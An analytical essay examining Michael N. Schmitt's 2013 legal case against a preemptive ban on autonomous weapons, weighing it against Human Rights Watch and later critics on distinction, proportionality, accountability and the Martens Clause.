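# Michael N. Schmitt's case against a preemptive ban on autonomous weapons

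## The call for a ban and the law Schmitt argues from

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Since 2012 lawyers, campaigners and governments have argued over a preemptive ban, a treaty prohibiting such weapons before any army fields them. The argument became prominent in November of that year, when the advocacy group Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School published a 50-page report, *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots*. Michael N. Schmitt, a military lawyer at the US Naval War College, answered it twice in the first half of 2013, once alone and once with his colleague Jeffrey Thurnher. He argued that international humanitarian law, the law on how wars may be fought, already governs these weapons well enough, and that a ban could lead to more deaths.

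When Human Rights Watch (2012) announced its report *Losing Humanity* on 19 November, it argued that fully autonomous weapons could not meet the requirements of international humanitarian law because they could not adequately tell soldiers from civilians or judge whether the civilian harm from an attack outweighed its military advantage. It also objected, on grounds that did not depend on the letter of the law, that machines have no compassion for their victims, that an autocrat could turn them on his own people, and that leaders might go to war more readily if fewer of their soldiers stood to die. The organisation expected difficulty in holding a commander, programmer or manufacturer legally responsible for what a robot did. It called for a treaty that would absolutely prohibit the development, production and use of the weapons, backed by national laws. It acknowledged that fully autonomous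 weapons did not yet exist, but reported that many experts expected them within 20 to 30 years.

Others had made the call earlier, as the academic blog Duck of Minerva pointed out on the day of the report. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of scientists and philosophers, had proposed in 2010 a norm against deploying autonomous weapons, and the campaign group Article 36 had suggested an outright ban in April 2012. Human Rights Watch was the most influential organisation to have joined them by then, which helps to explain why Schmitt targeted its report.

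Schmitt's first reply, subtitled "A Reply to the Critics", came out in the *Harvard National Security Journal* in February 2013. The critics were chiefly Human Rights Watch. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that later led the push for a treaty, was not among them because it had not yet launched. Its launch statement, *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), is dated 23 April 2013, and a conference report from the Campaign puts the founding meeting of non-governmental organisations in London one day earlier. Human Rights Watch initially coordinated the Campaign (Human Rights Watch, 2013). Schmitt's article with Thurnher followed in May. It derives in part from the February text and also opens with *Losing Humanity*. Its footnotes cite web pages that the two men consulted in February and March, so they had probably done much of the work before the Campaign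 went public.

Schmitt was chairman of the Naval War College's international law department when he wrote, and Thurnher, a lieutenant colonel in the US Army, taught there. Both articles carry a notice that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily those of the Department of Defense. The notice matters because Schmitt cites Pentagon policy often and mostly with approval. He had clashed with Human Rights Watch in print over the 2003 Iraq war, but in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013) he called its reports "deservedly influential" and wrote that the two usually found common ground.

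### The weapons in dispute

The definition Schmitt used, given at the start of this section, comes from a directive the Department of Defense issued on 2 November 2012, less than three weeks before the report. It covers more than the weapons in dispute, because it includes human-supervised weapons, which select and attack targets by themselves while an operator watches and can override them. US forces had operated two of these for many years, Aegis on warships and Patriot on land, both to defend against missiles that arrive at short notice. Israel's Iron Dome, which destroys incoming rockets, is another. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, pointed out that Human Rights Watch had not suggested banning such weapons.

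A fire-and-forget missile has even less autonomy. The pilot identifies a target, and the missile then locks on and needs no further help. The Pentagon classes it as semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. Such weapons were common by 2013.

The dispute is over fully autonomous weapons, which would find, choose and attack targets without human supervision. Schmitt argued that people would still be involved, because a designer or operator has to program the machine's limits. Schmitt and Thurnher added that an operator also has to decide to send it into a particular area. They wrote that no country was contemplating a machine that would hunt down enemies without restrictions on where it operated or what it attacked. Much of Schmitt's case depends on the human decisions made before an attack, because he expects the law to govern them.

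Supervised and fully autonomous weapons differ less than the labels suggest. According to Schmitt and Thurnher, the only substantive difference is that a person able to override the supervised weapon "carefully monitors" it. The distinction therefore depends largely on how careful the monitoring is. An operator who has two seconds to object, or who has learned to trust whatever the screen shows, supervises in name only, and Human Rights Watch had already called the effectiveness of human oversight over armed robots questionable.

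### The rules on attack

Most of the rules Schmitt relies on appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined the treaty, but in his view most of the relevant rules bind it anyway because they are also customary international law, which arises from what states do in the belief that the law requires it.

Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. Article 48 of the Protocol states the principle, and Articles 51(2) and 52(1) prohibit targeting civilians and civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. The International Court of Justice has called distinction one of the "cardinal" principles of this body of law.

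Proportionality governs attacks on lawful targets that will also hurt civilians. Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) prohibit an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The words "expected" and "anticipated" mean that an attack is judged by what the attacker could reasonably foresee, not by its outcome. Schmitt gives the example of a commander who reasonably expects five civilian deaths but causes fifteen. If five would not have been excessive, the commander has not broken the rule. Schmitt did not think a machine would be able to make such a judgment alone any time soon.

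Article 57 also requires an attacker to take precautions. The attacker must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one, call off an attack that turns out to be disproportionate, and give civilians effective warning where circumstances permit. If several targets would yield a similar advantage, the attacker must pick the one that endangers civilians least. In Schmitt's example, a force that wants to cut the enemy's electricity temporarily may not send an autonomous weapon against substations if attacking the transmission lines is feasible, would work as well and would put fewer civilians at risk. The article also covers the choice of weapon, so an attacker may not use an autonomous weapon where a human-controlled one would do the job with less civilian harm and without significant extra risk to its operator. Schmitt considered this duty the key to the controversy and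 found it somewhat inexplicable that *Losing Humanity* had not examined it.

Legal review takes place before anyone uses the weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. As Schmitt reads customary law, states outside the Protocol need only make sure that a weapon is lawful before they use it, and may leave the review until development is over. US policy went further and required one review before formal development of an autonomous weapon and another before fielding.

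In a review of this kind, lawyers consider the weapon's intended use in the abstract. They do not generally ask whether attacks with it will be proportionate, because that depends on the target's military value and on who is nearby when it is attacked. Schmitt therefore doubted that the reviews would block autonomous weapons as a class. In his view, most of the protection of civilians has to come from the rules that apply at the time of an attack.

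### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

Schmitt mainly objects that *Losing Humanity* blurred two questions that the law keeps apart: whether a weapon is unlawful per se, meaning forbidden whatever the target, and whether someone has used a lawful weapon unlawfully. A soldier who shoots a civilian with a rifle commits a crime, but rifles remain lawful weapons. Biological weapons are unlawful per se, so an army may not use them even against enemy troops. A weapon must pass both tests before it can be used lawfully, as Schmitt and Thurnher put it, but an attack that fails the second test does not make the weapon itself unlawful.

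There are few general grounds for calling a weapon unlawful per se. Article 35(2) prohibits weapons that cause combatants unnecessary suffering. This rule has little to do with autonomy, because it concerns what a weapon does to the person it hits, not how the weapon was aimed. A robot that dropped bombs with fragments designed to be hard to find in a wound would be unlawful because of the bombs. Article 51(4)(c) prohibits weapons whose effects nobody can contain, such as a contagion, and a robot that spread one would also be unlawful because of what it carried.

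The remaining provision, Article 51(4)(b), covers weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. The charge by Human Rights Watch has some force here, since a machine that cannot tell a soldier from a farmer looks like a weapon that nobody can aim. Schmitt answered with the SCUD missiles that Iraq fired in the Gulf War of 1990–91. Iraq's use of them against cities was "undeniably unlawful", because they were too inaccurate to reliably hit the military targets there. But Iraq could also have fired them at troops in open desert, and SCUDs did strike very large military installations without seriously endangering civilians. Because the missile had lawful uses, it was not unlawful per se.

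He then applied the same reasoning to a machine that cannot recognise civilians at all. A commander might send it against a tank formation in a remote part of the desert, or release it from a warship on the high seas far from shipping routes. No civilians would be there for it to mistake for soldiers. Using it to attack along a road that carries both military and civilian traffic would be illegal, but the weapon would still not be unlawful per se.

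Schmitt set a limit to this argument. The test is whether a weapon has any lawful use *given its intended use*. An autonomous anti-personnel weapon designed for cities will operate where civilians and fighters regularly mix, so it must be able to tell them apart. If it cannot, it is already unlawful per se, and no new treaty is needed. A weapon that lacks this ability but is meant for empty places avoids being unlawful per se only if its range or programming keeps it out of inhabited ones. In May Schmitt and Thurnher added that such weapons must arguably be limited in time as well, "since few areas are always completely devoid of civilians". The legal standard can also rise as technology improves. Many of the bombs that air forces dropped from high altitude in the Second World War would count as indiscriminate today, and a crude autonomous weapon could also come to count as indiscriminate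 once better ones exist.

Human Rights Watch had claimed that fully autonomous weapons as such could not comply with the law. One lawful use of one such weapon is enough to disprove that claim, and the desert example provides it. But the sentence from *Losing Humanity* that Schmitt was attacking was about telling soldiers from civilians "especially in contemporary combat environments", and few of those are empty deserts. The legal scholar Markus Wagner, whom Schmitt and Thurnher cite to disagree with, accepted that lawful settings might exist but thought them so rare that the weapons would be useless. The desert example does not refute Wagner, because it does not show that autonomous weapons can obey the law where civilians are present. Schmitt believed that this was possible too, but it needs a separate argument.

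A further difficulty with the appeal to intended use is that the state that builds a weapon also says what it is for. A machine that its makers describe as a desert weapon can pass legal review even if it cannot recognise civilians. If a commander under pressure later sends it into a town, only the rules on use forbid the attack. Schmitt would reply that this is true of every weapon and that the commander would be guilty of a war crime. Whether that reply is good enough depends on how well the rules on use restrain people in practice, and Schmitt conceded that the unlawful use of lawful weapons is "far from rare".

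The distinction between unlawful weapons and unlawful uses of weapons does not settle whether states should adopt a ban. Schmitt observed that if Human Rights Watch were right about the law, autonomous weapons would already be illegal, even without a treaty. But states also use treaties to prohibit what general law does not. The conventions on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions bind the countries that joined them, and the United States joined neither. A government could accept everything Schmitt wrote about SCUDs and deserts and still want such a treaty for autonomous weapons.

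So his division leaves open whether the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack can restrain a weapon when no person chooses the individual target, and whether a ban would protect people better even if those rules can.

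## Whether existing rules can govern autonomous attacks

Human Rights Watch argued that no robot could weigh civilian deaths against military gain, because that takes human judgment. Schmitt and Thurnher largely accept this premise, and doubt that autonomous weapons will in the foreseeable future be able to make the subjective evaluations the law requires. In their view, this does not make the weapons unlawful, because people will still make those evaluations, but earlier.

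In Schmitt and Thurnher's account, whoever programs the weapon decides how much risk to civilians is tolerable and turns that decision into numerical limits that software can compare with sensor readings. A commander then decides whether to send the weapon into a particular place, and has to understand those limits as well as the weapon's range and blast radius. After launch, the weapon only applies the limits, and if an attack would exceed one, it holds fire or requests guidance from an operator. Schmitt and Thurnher call the limits "shut-down criteria" and compare them to rules of engagement, the orders that tell soldiers when they may shoot and that are often stricter than the law. They expect armed forces to set the limits cautiously, if only because no human will be in the loop.

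### How many civilians for a tank

Proportionality is the hardest test of this account, because it compares expected civilian harm with expected military advantage. Software could estimate the harm, since armed forces already have a procedure for doing so. It considers the weapon's precision and blast, the tactics of the attack, the chance that civilians are in nearby buildings, and what those buildings are made of. But the resulting casualty estimate only determines how senior an officer must approve the attack. That officer still has to judge whether the target is worth the expected deaths.

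A target's military value depends on the state of the war. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of a command post whose destruction would kill five civilians. Destroying it early in a conflict brings a greater advantage than destroying it when the enemy is in disarray and close to defeat. Likewise, a tank firing on friendly troops matters more than one far from the front.

Schmitt and Thurnher do not expect machines to judge proportionality alone, so they would have a person set the acceptable harm in advance. The weapon would carry a limit for each kind of target, which someone had already judged to be generally proportionate. For an enemy tank they suggest one civilian, which "would generally be reasonable during high order conflict". The weapon could then attack a tank if the expected harm was one civilian death, but not two. If the fighting became so limited that destroying a tank would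 not justify any civilian death, the commander could not use a weapon with that limit fixed. Operators could reset an adjustable one before launch, or remotely while it searched for targets. Later versions might change the limit themselves, within rules that people had written. They could raise it for a tank heading towards the front, or for a concentration of tanks, since each tank is more dangerous when others are with it.

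The figure need not be exact. The Red Cross commentary on Additional Protocol I allows commanders a "fairly broad margin of judgment", and the legal test is whether the decision was reasonable. Schmitt and Thurnher add that people in combat cannot account for every eventuality either, and that machines should not be held to a higher legal standard than people.

In his February article, Schmitt wrote that operators would have to be able to adjust the limits to the phase of the conflict and the area of operations, but the May article also accepts a fixed limit if it is very conservative. A fixed limit is a weaker safeguard because developers set it, possibly long before anyone knows which battle the weapon will be used in, and the commander can only accept it or not use the weapon.

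*Jus in bello and jus ad bellum arguments against autonomy in weapons*, by the international lawyer Daniele Amoroso (2017), calls Schmitt's scheme an oversimplification. Amoroso thinks most of the campaigners' concerns are well founded, but faults them for repeating their case instead of answering their opponents. Drawing on work by Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, he argues that proportionality binds an attacker throughout the attack, not only while planning it. Circumstances may change after launch, so the acceptable level of harm has to change with them. If people make the adjustments in real time, the weapon is hardly autonomous and is arguably under meaningful human control. If the machine makes them, it needs far more sophisticated software than Schmitt describes.

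Part of this criticism is mistaken, because Schmitt did not propose to fix the values permanently. The February article, which Amoroso cites, provides for adjustment by operators and for software that refines the limit during a mission. But the dilemma remains, because a weapon can react only to changes that its sensors detect and that a programmer thought to include. It can count tanks, but it may be unable to detect that the enemy army collapsed that morning, which on Schmitt and Thurnher's own reasoning would lower the value of its target.

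An operator could radio new information to the weapon if the link held. But elsewhere in the same article, Schmitt and Thurnher argue that armies will want autonomous weapons partly because an enemy can jam the link to a remotely controlled weapon, and partly because human operators may be too slow. Remote updates are therefore least dependable in the conditions that lead armies to want autonomy.

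### Time since the last human decision

Schmitt and Thurnher acknowledge that the longer it has been since a person last programmed the weapon, the greater the risk of results the commander did not anticipate, and the less reasonable the decision to use it generally becomes. For instance, a programmer may have relied on a study of when civilians move through an area, and their habits may since have changed. For weapons that operate under water or amid heavy jamming, the launch will probably be the last opportunity for human judgment.

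Existing weapons can already strike long after launch. The May article mentions an American cruise missile that could fly up to 2,000 miles, which takes considerable time. But it also describes an unmanned vessel, then being designed for the Pentagon, that would hunt submarines for up to 90 days, although at least at first a person would have to approve any attack. Without that approval, the commander who launched the vessel would be responsible for a decision to fire that it might make in its twelfth week at sea. The article sets no maximum period and relies on the commander to judge what is reasonable, so two careful officers could reach very different answers.

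### Doubt about who is a civilian

Article 50(1) of the Protocol requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Schmitt reads this as barring an attack only when the doubt would make a reasonable attacker hesitate in the same circumstances. As a rule of thumb for machines, he and Thurnher suggest that a weapon should hold fire if a reasonable human attacker with the same information would.

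To apply the rule, software would assign values to what the sensors detect. A small body suggests a child and makes it much less likely that the person is a combatant, while carrying or firing a weapon makes it more likely. A person would set the level of doubt at which the machine refrains from attack, and could allow more doubt on a "hot" battlefield than in a quiet area. In February Schmitt wrote that an operator who let the weapon attack despite unreasonable doubt would violate the ban on indiscriminate attacks. He and Thurnher also see an advantage over soldiers, because a machine has no life to protect and its programmers can therefore make it hold fire until someone shoots at it.

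These examples work less well where civilians also carry guns. Nathan G. Wood, who works on the ethics and law of war at the Hamburg University of Technology, addresses this problem in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (*Texas National Security Review*, December 2025), a defence of autonomous weapons. He credits Schmitt with an early version of a similar argument. Where armies wear uniforms and drive tanks, Wood writes, telling soldiers from civilians is largely a matter of recognising objects. In a civil war, this may be practically impossible for both soldiers and machines while nobody is fighting, so they must often wait for a hostile act. Machines would miss some people who are taking part, such as lookouts or someone directing mortar fire by phone. Wood suggests programming the machines to treat such people as civilians until there is conclusive evidence otherwise, which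 protects civilians at some military disadvantage.

Wood mainly argues that the duty of distinction falls on the people who attack, not on their weapons. He imagines an enemy headquarters in a city with five to ten civilians inside, such as cleaners and secretaries, and assumes that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building and slightly endanger a neighbouring office block. A small armed drone would shoot the soldiers, but it would probably also kill three to five civilians, because it sometimes misidentifies a mop as a rifle or a telephone receiver as a pistol. Wood concludes that the attacker may use the drone and, other things being equal, must prefer it to the bomb.

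Wood treats the two cases alike, even though the bomb kills the cleaner incidentally and the drone picks the cleaner out and shoots. In each case, the attacker has aimed the weapon at the headquarters and knows that civilians will die. In Wood's view, the drone is not an agent and cannot attack anyone in the legal sense. It only executes a process that a person started, much as a guided missile follows its program.

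This reply depends on treating the whole raid as one attack, which begins when the commander releases the drone. If each shot counts as an attack, the rule on doubt applies to each person in the drone's sights, and Schmitt and Thurnher's rule of thumb is a problem for Wood, since a reasonable soldier might well see a mop in the same camera image. The choice also affects Amoroso's objection. If the attack is essentially over at launch, a commander can fulfil the duty to weigh civilian harm then, but if it continues while the weapon searches, the duty continues too. Wood's example does show that a machine that makes mistakes can still kill fewer civilians than a lawful bomb, but his commander knows the error rate for that building in advance, and a real commander might not.

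The law also forbids attacks on soldiers who have surrendered or are incapacitated by wounds, and Amoroso points out that this rule applies even where there are no civilians. It therefore applies to Schmitt's tank battle in the remote desert, where crews may climb out with their hands up. Wood answers that the law protects soldiers who *clearly* express an intention to surrender, and that machines can recognise raised hands and discarded weapons. As for the wounded, he argues that attackers are judged by the information reasonably available to them, so the law does not require a pilot to notice what an infantryman in the trench would see.

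That is a fair account of how the law treats pilots, but it has the uncomfortable result that the user of a machine with poorer sensors has to notice less. Wood's safeguard is that poor sensors also limit where a commander may send the weapon. He accepts that a weapon certain to kill every enemy soldier would be unlawful, because the law forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

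### What legal review can catch

Legal review of a weapon does not cover individual attacks, but it seems the natural place to check the numbers chosen in advance, on which so much depends. Schmitt and Thurnher expect the reviewing lawyers to work closely with engineers on reliability and testing, and they hold that any significant modification of a weapon requires a new review.

The tank example shows a gap in Schmitt's account. By setting a fixed limit of one civilian per tank, the developers build a proportionality judgment into the weapon. Yet Schmitt leaves proportionality out of the legal review unless using the weapon makes civilian harm inevitable and predictable in scope, as with malware written for one particular operation. On this view, the reviewing lawyers need not ask whether one is the right number, and that duty falls on the commander who launches the weapon.

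US policy narrowed the gap by requiring realistic testing, training for operators and approval by senior officials before the Pentagon fielded a weapon of this kind. But the Pentagon had set these rules for itself, and Schmitt and Thurnher expected them to evolve as the technology improved.

### Who answers for an unlawful killing

Human Rights Watch had asked who would be responsible if a fully autonomous weapon killed someone unlawfully. Schmitt answered that a human always decides how to program the weapon. Anyone who programs it to commit war crimes is guilty of them. An operator who sends a machine that cannot recognise civilians into an area where they mix with fighters commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack. Superiors are also guilty if they ordered the crime, or if they knew of it and did nothing to prevent or punish it. Schmitt and Thurnher exempt designers unless they built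 the weapon specifically to commit a war crime. They conclude that "humans will always be accountable" for the use of these weapons.

Amoroso agrees that such cases are uncontroversial. The hard case is an error that nobody intended or foresaw. Suppose that a weapon has passed its tests and a commander launches it within its limits, but an unexpected combination of conditions leads it to fire on a bus. A war crime requires intent, knowledge or at least recklessness, and it may be that nobody here had any of them. In April 2015 Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic published a report on this problem, *Mind the Gap: The Lack of Accountability for Killer Robots*. Amoroso cites it to support his view that very probably no one would be criminally liable, even for conduct that undeniably amounted to a war crime. He adds that many people help build and use such a weapon, often with no single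 person to blame, and that even its designers may be unable to explain what it did.

He also rejects command responsibility, the doctrine that makes superiors liable for crimes they should have prevented, because a commander cannot be expected to foresee what an unpredictable machine will do. This objection only partly answers Schmitt, who applied the doctrine to the superiors of human programmers and operators and did not treat the robot as a subordinate. However, Schmitt's account therefore does not cover the hard case, in which no human subordinate has committed a crime.

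The legal scholar Neha Jain has proposed closing the gap by convicting people who knew a launch was dangerous, even if they did not know what might go wrong. Amoroso objects that this comes close to punishing people without fault and could make scapegoats of those most directly involved.

Schmitt reasonably replies that weapons have always malfunctioned. He compares an autonomous weapon that strays outside its limits to a missile that loses its guidance, which does not necessarily make anyone a criminal. The comparison is less convincing when the machine works as built and chooses the wrong target. When a soldier shoots at a bus, a court can ask what the soldier saw and whether firing was reckless, but when a machine does, the court can question only people who did not choose the target. Amoroso argues that the direct perpetrator almost disappears, and he considers this the campaigners' most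 solid argument. The state might still be responsible, but he thinks state responsibility cannot deter or punish as a criminal trial does.

Wood attributes any violation to the person who deployed the weapon because, he argues, that person can predict what it will do. He says the law will permit fewer deployments of less predictable weapons, so a commander who launches one carelessly may be at fault for the launch itself. This narrows the accountability gap but does not close it, because there may be unlawful killings for which no one is criminally liable, even though people remain answerable for the decision to launch. The phrase "always accountable" is therefore too strong if it means that someone will be criminally liable for every unlawful killing.

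### The Martens clause

The last safeguard is the Martens Clause, which the Russian jurist Fyodor Martens proposed for the Hague Convention of 1899 and which later treaties repeat. In cases that treaties do not cover, it keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch wanted legal reviews to test autonomous weapons against the clause, and the International Committee of the Red Cross thinks reviews should test new weapons in general against it.

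Schmitt reads the Martens Clause as applying, by its terms, only where no treaty rule does, and states have adopted many rules on weapons since 1899. He considers it exceptionally unlikely that a new weapon would satisfy all of them and still be unlawful under the clause alone.

Amoroso compares Schmitt's position on the Martens Clause to an argument Russia made in the nuclear weapons case before the International Court of Justice in the 1990s. Russia contended that the clause no longer applied because the Geneva Conventions and their Protocols formed a complete code. The court rejected this and called the clause an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology. Schmitt quotes the same words but gives them little weight. He and Amoroso disagree about what counts as a gap in the law. Schmitt holds that the general rules on attack cover every weapon, including those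 not yet invented. Amoroso argues that those rules developed around weapons under human control and cannot be applied mechanically to a weapon that selects its own targets.

Even if the clause applies, it is uncertain what it forbids. Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur on unlawful killings, argued that a person facing a machine has no chance, however slim, of appealing to the enemy's humanity. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher doubted that the mere possibility of mercy makes a difference to victims who never receive it. Amoroso finds evidence of public conscience in government statements, open letters from AI researchers and surveys that found widespread hostility to the weapons, but he admits that lawyers disagree about whose conscience counts. He does not think the clause can outlaw autonomous weapons by itself, but he values it as leverage for those who want states to negotiate a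 prohibition.

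## What a ban would add and what it would cost

Schmitt thought a treaty ban would be either redundant or too broad. If no autonomous weapon can comply with international humanitarian law, all of them are already unlawful and a ban adds nothing. If some can comply, a total ban would also prohibit weapons that armies could use lawfully, perhaps with less harm to civilians than their current weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) rebuts sixteen arguments against a ban and cites Schmitt for several of them.

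### What a treaty would add

International humanitarian law mostly governs how armies use weapons. A state that built an unlawful weapon but never used it would not break the rules on attack. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that also prohibits development and production, so that the weapons never reach governments or armed groups with little regard for the law. Such a ban would add to existing law even if every autonomous weapon were already illegal to use.

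The ban on development would cover only research on technology that is useful solely for fully autonomous weapons or explicitly intended for them, not work on self-driving cars or remotely piloted drones. This narrow scope protects civilian research but also limits what the ban could prevent. Software that lets a drone recognise and follow a vehicle has many peaceful uses, so a state could lawfully develop much of what it needed for an autonomous weapon.

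Human Rights Watch also expects a treaty to make the law clearer. In 2016 it knew of fewer than 30 states with a procedure for the legal review of new weapons, and of no state that had disclosed a review rejecting a weapon. Each government therefore decides for itself, usually in secret, whether its weapons are lawful, while a treaty would set one rule for all its members. But that rule would be only as clear as the treaty's definition of the banned weapons, and Human Rights Watch would leave the details of the definition to the end of the negotiations, as states did with landmines and cluster munitions. It wants to prohibit weapons that select and fire on targets without meaningful human control, meaning control over each attack. Schmitt and Thurnher would say that a commander who sets a weapon's limits and launches it is already in control.

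The third benefit is stigma, which Human Rights Watch thinks would influence even states that stayed outside the treaty. In their 2022 article *Beyond the Ban*, University of Copenhagen researchers Trabucco and Heller doubt this. They call the success of the landmine treaty pyrrhic because nearly every state that had made, traded or used mines either refused to ratify it or rejected a categorical ban. This is an overstatement, since Britain, France and Italy had all made mines and still joined the treaty. But the United States, Russia and China did not join, and Trabucco and Heller count all three among the most active developers of autonomous weapons.

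Human Rights Watch answers the charge that a ban would be too broad by arguing that one can almost always imagine a lawful use for a condemned weapon. Defenders of cluster munitions pointed out that an army could drop them on a military target in an empty desert, but armies then used them in populated areas, including in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. Human Rights Watch expects the same of autonomous weapons, so it also rejects a treaty that would only restrict them to certain places or purposes. Once an army owns the weapons, it may be tempted to break the restrictions in desperate circumstances, and outsiders would have to investigate each use to find out whether it had, whereas any use would violate a total ban.

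This is a good answer to Schmitt's desert example, but not to his claim that autonomous weapons might protect civilians in towns as well. If they did, wider use would be an argument in their favour.

### When the autonomous weapon harms fewer civilians

That claim rests on the duty to choose the feasible weapon that endangers civilians least. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a force wants to destroy an ammunition depot on the edge of a town. It expects a remotely piloted drone to kill two civilians and an autonomous one to kill four. Both are equally likely to destroy the depot, and the pilot is safe. The law already forbids using the autonomous drone here, so a ban would protect civilians only if the attacker was otherwise going to break the law.

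If the figures were reversed, the autonomous drone would kill two civilians and the piloted one four. If four deaths would not be excessive for this depot, a force without an autonomous drone could lawfully send the piloted one. A ban would then result in two more civilian deaths. Schmitt thinks critics of the weapons have missed this consequence.

His conclusion depends on what the attacker would do under a ban. If the depot's military value justified no more than three deaths, only the autonomous drone could lawfully attack it. A ban would prevent the attack, and the two civilians would live. Schmitt specifies that the human-controlled attack must be proportionate but does not discuss what happens when it is not.

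A ban might also leave the attacker with a better weapon than today's piloted drone. Schmitt gives three reasons why an autonomous weapon might do less harm: it could carry non-lethal weapons that crewed systems lack, it could have better sensors, or it could make better decisions than a person in some settings, such as very dangerous ones. Only the third requires the machine itself to decide whether to fire. Engineers could put the sensors and non-lethal weapons on a remotely controlled machine, and Human Rights Watch notes that existing semi-autonomous weapons already use autonomous features to improve precision.

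### When it harms more

In the first set of figures, the autonomous drone kills four civilians and the alternative kills two. Even so, the commander may be allowed to send the drone if the alternative is a crewed aircraft that has to fly through heavy air defences. The attacker must take all *feasible* precautions, but on Schmitt and Thurnher's reading, that means accepting extra danger only where a reasonable attacker would. The four deaths must still not be excessive. Under a ban, the commander would have to either risk the crew, which would save two civilians, or call off the attack, which would save all four.

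The same can happen if the autonomous weapon is more likely to work. If it had a 90% chance of destroying the depot and the alternative had a 50% chance, the attacker would not have to choose the alternative, because the duty does not require giving up military advantage.

Schmitt does not say what a ban would do in such cases. At one point he writes that an army may use an autonomous weapon only if no other available weapon could achieve the same result with less civilian harm. The rule is less strict than this wording suggests. His fuller statement of it also lets the attacker consider the operator's safety, and he concedes that the rule has "a fair degree of elasticity".

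He also argues that humanitarian law does not oblige attackers to accept risk, and that it protects soldiers too. Until the fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, the law dealt almost entirely with soldiers. He concludes that outlawing a weapon that spares soldiers without adding to the danger for civilians would go against the law's purpose. But in the example of the crewed aircraft, the weapon does add to the danger for civilians, so his conclusion does not apply.

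A ban would therefore increase civilian deaths in some attacks and reduce them in others. Its overall effect depends on how often each kind of attack occurs, and Schmitt offers no estimate.

Civilian deaths also depend on the number of attacks, so a weapon that kills fewer civilians per attack can still kill more over a whole war. Suppose an army makes ten attacks with crewed aircraft and kills four civilians in each, for a total of forty. Autonomous weapons halve the deaths per attack, but because no pilots are at risk, the army now makes thirty attacks and kills sixty civilians. Each of these attacks could be lawful, because proportionality applies to each attack separately and doesn't limit how many there are. These figures are invented too, and more attacks might end a war sooner.

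Some commentators count the safety of the attacker's own forces as part of an attack's military advantage, which would justify more civilian deaths and could increase the use of autonomous weapons. Schmitt and Thurnher disagree in a footnote, and consider the safety of those forces only when asking which precautions are feasible. Their approach keeps force safety from inflating the value of a target, but commanders would still have less reason to hold back.

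### What armies would gain

Schmitt and Thurnher say that autonomous weapons, besides being fast and resistant to jamming, keep soldiers out of danger and need fewer people to operate. By some estimates, a single Predator drone took at least 55 people to operate. Schmitt and Thurnher also think an army without autonomous weapons would always be reacting to a faster enemy that had them.

Human Rights Watch answers that other weapons offer many of the same benefits. Remotely piloted drones already keep their operators safe, and automatic defences can shoot down missiles quickly while following a more predictable program. This argument is strong for operator safety and missile defence but weaker for jamming, because a remotely piloted drone is of little use once it has lost its link. Human Rights Watch considers an attack without a link too dangerous, since nobody could override a bad decision.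 A ban would therefore bring a real military disadvantage, especially against an enemy that is good at jamming.

The value of speed is harder to judge because it depends on what the other side has. Faster weapons give an army an advantage only until its opponent has them too, and then the war moves too fast for either side to control. Human Rights Watch warns that a malfunction in one swarm could set off a massive attack and a response in kind, and that states racing to keep up would field weapons they had not properly tested. A treaty that bound both sides could prevent this, but one that bound only one side would leave it at the disadvantage Schmitt and Thurnher describe.

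### Whether people or machines make worse mistakes

Schmitt's claim that a machine may sometimes decide better than a person rests partly on people's record of bad decisions. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 and killed 290 people. The ship's computers correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack them. The US investigation suggested that stress and "scenario fulfillment", unconsciously fitting evidence to one's expectations, may have played a major role. In 1994 two American F-15 pilots flew close enough to see two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down, killing 26 people.

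During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot is a supervised weapon, but supervision did not prevent the Tornado shootdown. The system classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and its operators, who had little time to decide, fired.

The *Vincennes* carried another supervised weapon, Aegis, so both disasters involved people working with partly automated systems. The *Vincennes* crew disregarded correct readings that the airliner was climbing, while the other crew acted on a false reading. The correct readings don't show that a machine would have spared the airliner, because warplanes climb too. A few incidents cannot establish whether people or machines are more reliable, and Schmitt concludes from the two he cites only that a human in the loop is "not a panacea".

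Trabucco and Heller cite an estimate that soldiers' misidentification of targets caused nearly half of all civilian casualties in the war in Afghanistan. They report that friendly fire destroyed 27 of the 35 American tanks and fighting vehicles lost in the 1991 Gulf War. They also cite research showing that noise, heat, lack of sleep and fear impair soldiers' judgment, and an experiment in which people holding a gun were more likely to see guns in the hands of others.

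In one of their examples, American soldiers in Afghanistan saw a group of people cutting grass in an area where the soldiers had been attacked before. The people were using their headscarves to carry the grass, so the soldiers mistook them for men. The soldiers also mistook the sickles for guns and opened fire, killing one person and injuring four. All five were female and between six and seventeen years old.

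A machine would not have been afraid or tired, and Trabucco and Heller think that autonomous weapons may eventually do better in such situations. They admit that machines still had trouble recognising objects in many combat settings, especially dense cities. They cite as a sign of progress a security scanner that could identify the type of weapon a person was carrying with nearly 95 per cent accuracy, but it scanned people passing through doorways and turnstiles, not farmers in a distant field. Even a small error rate can be deadly where almost everyone is a civilian. If a machine wrongly detected a weapon on one unarmed person in twenty, it would identify five people as targets in a crowd of a hundred unarmed civilians.

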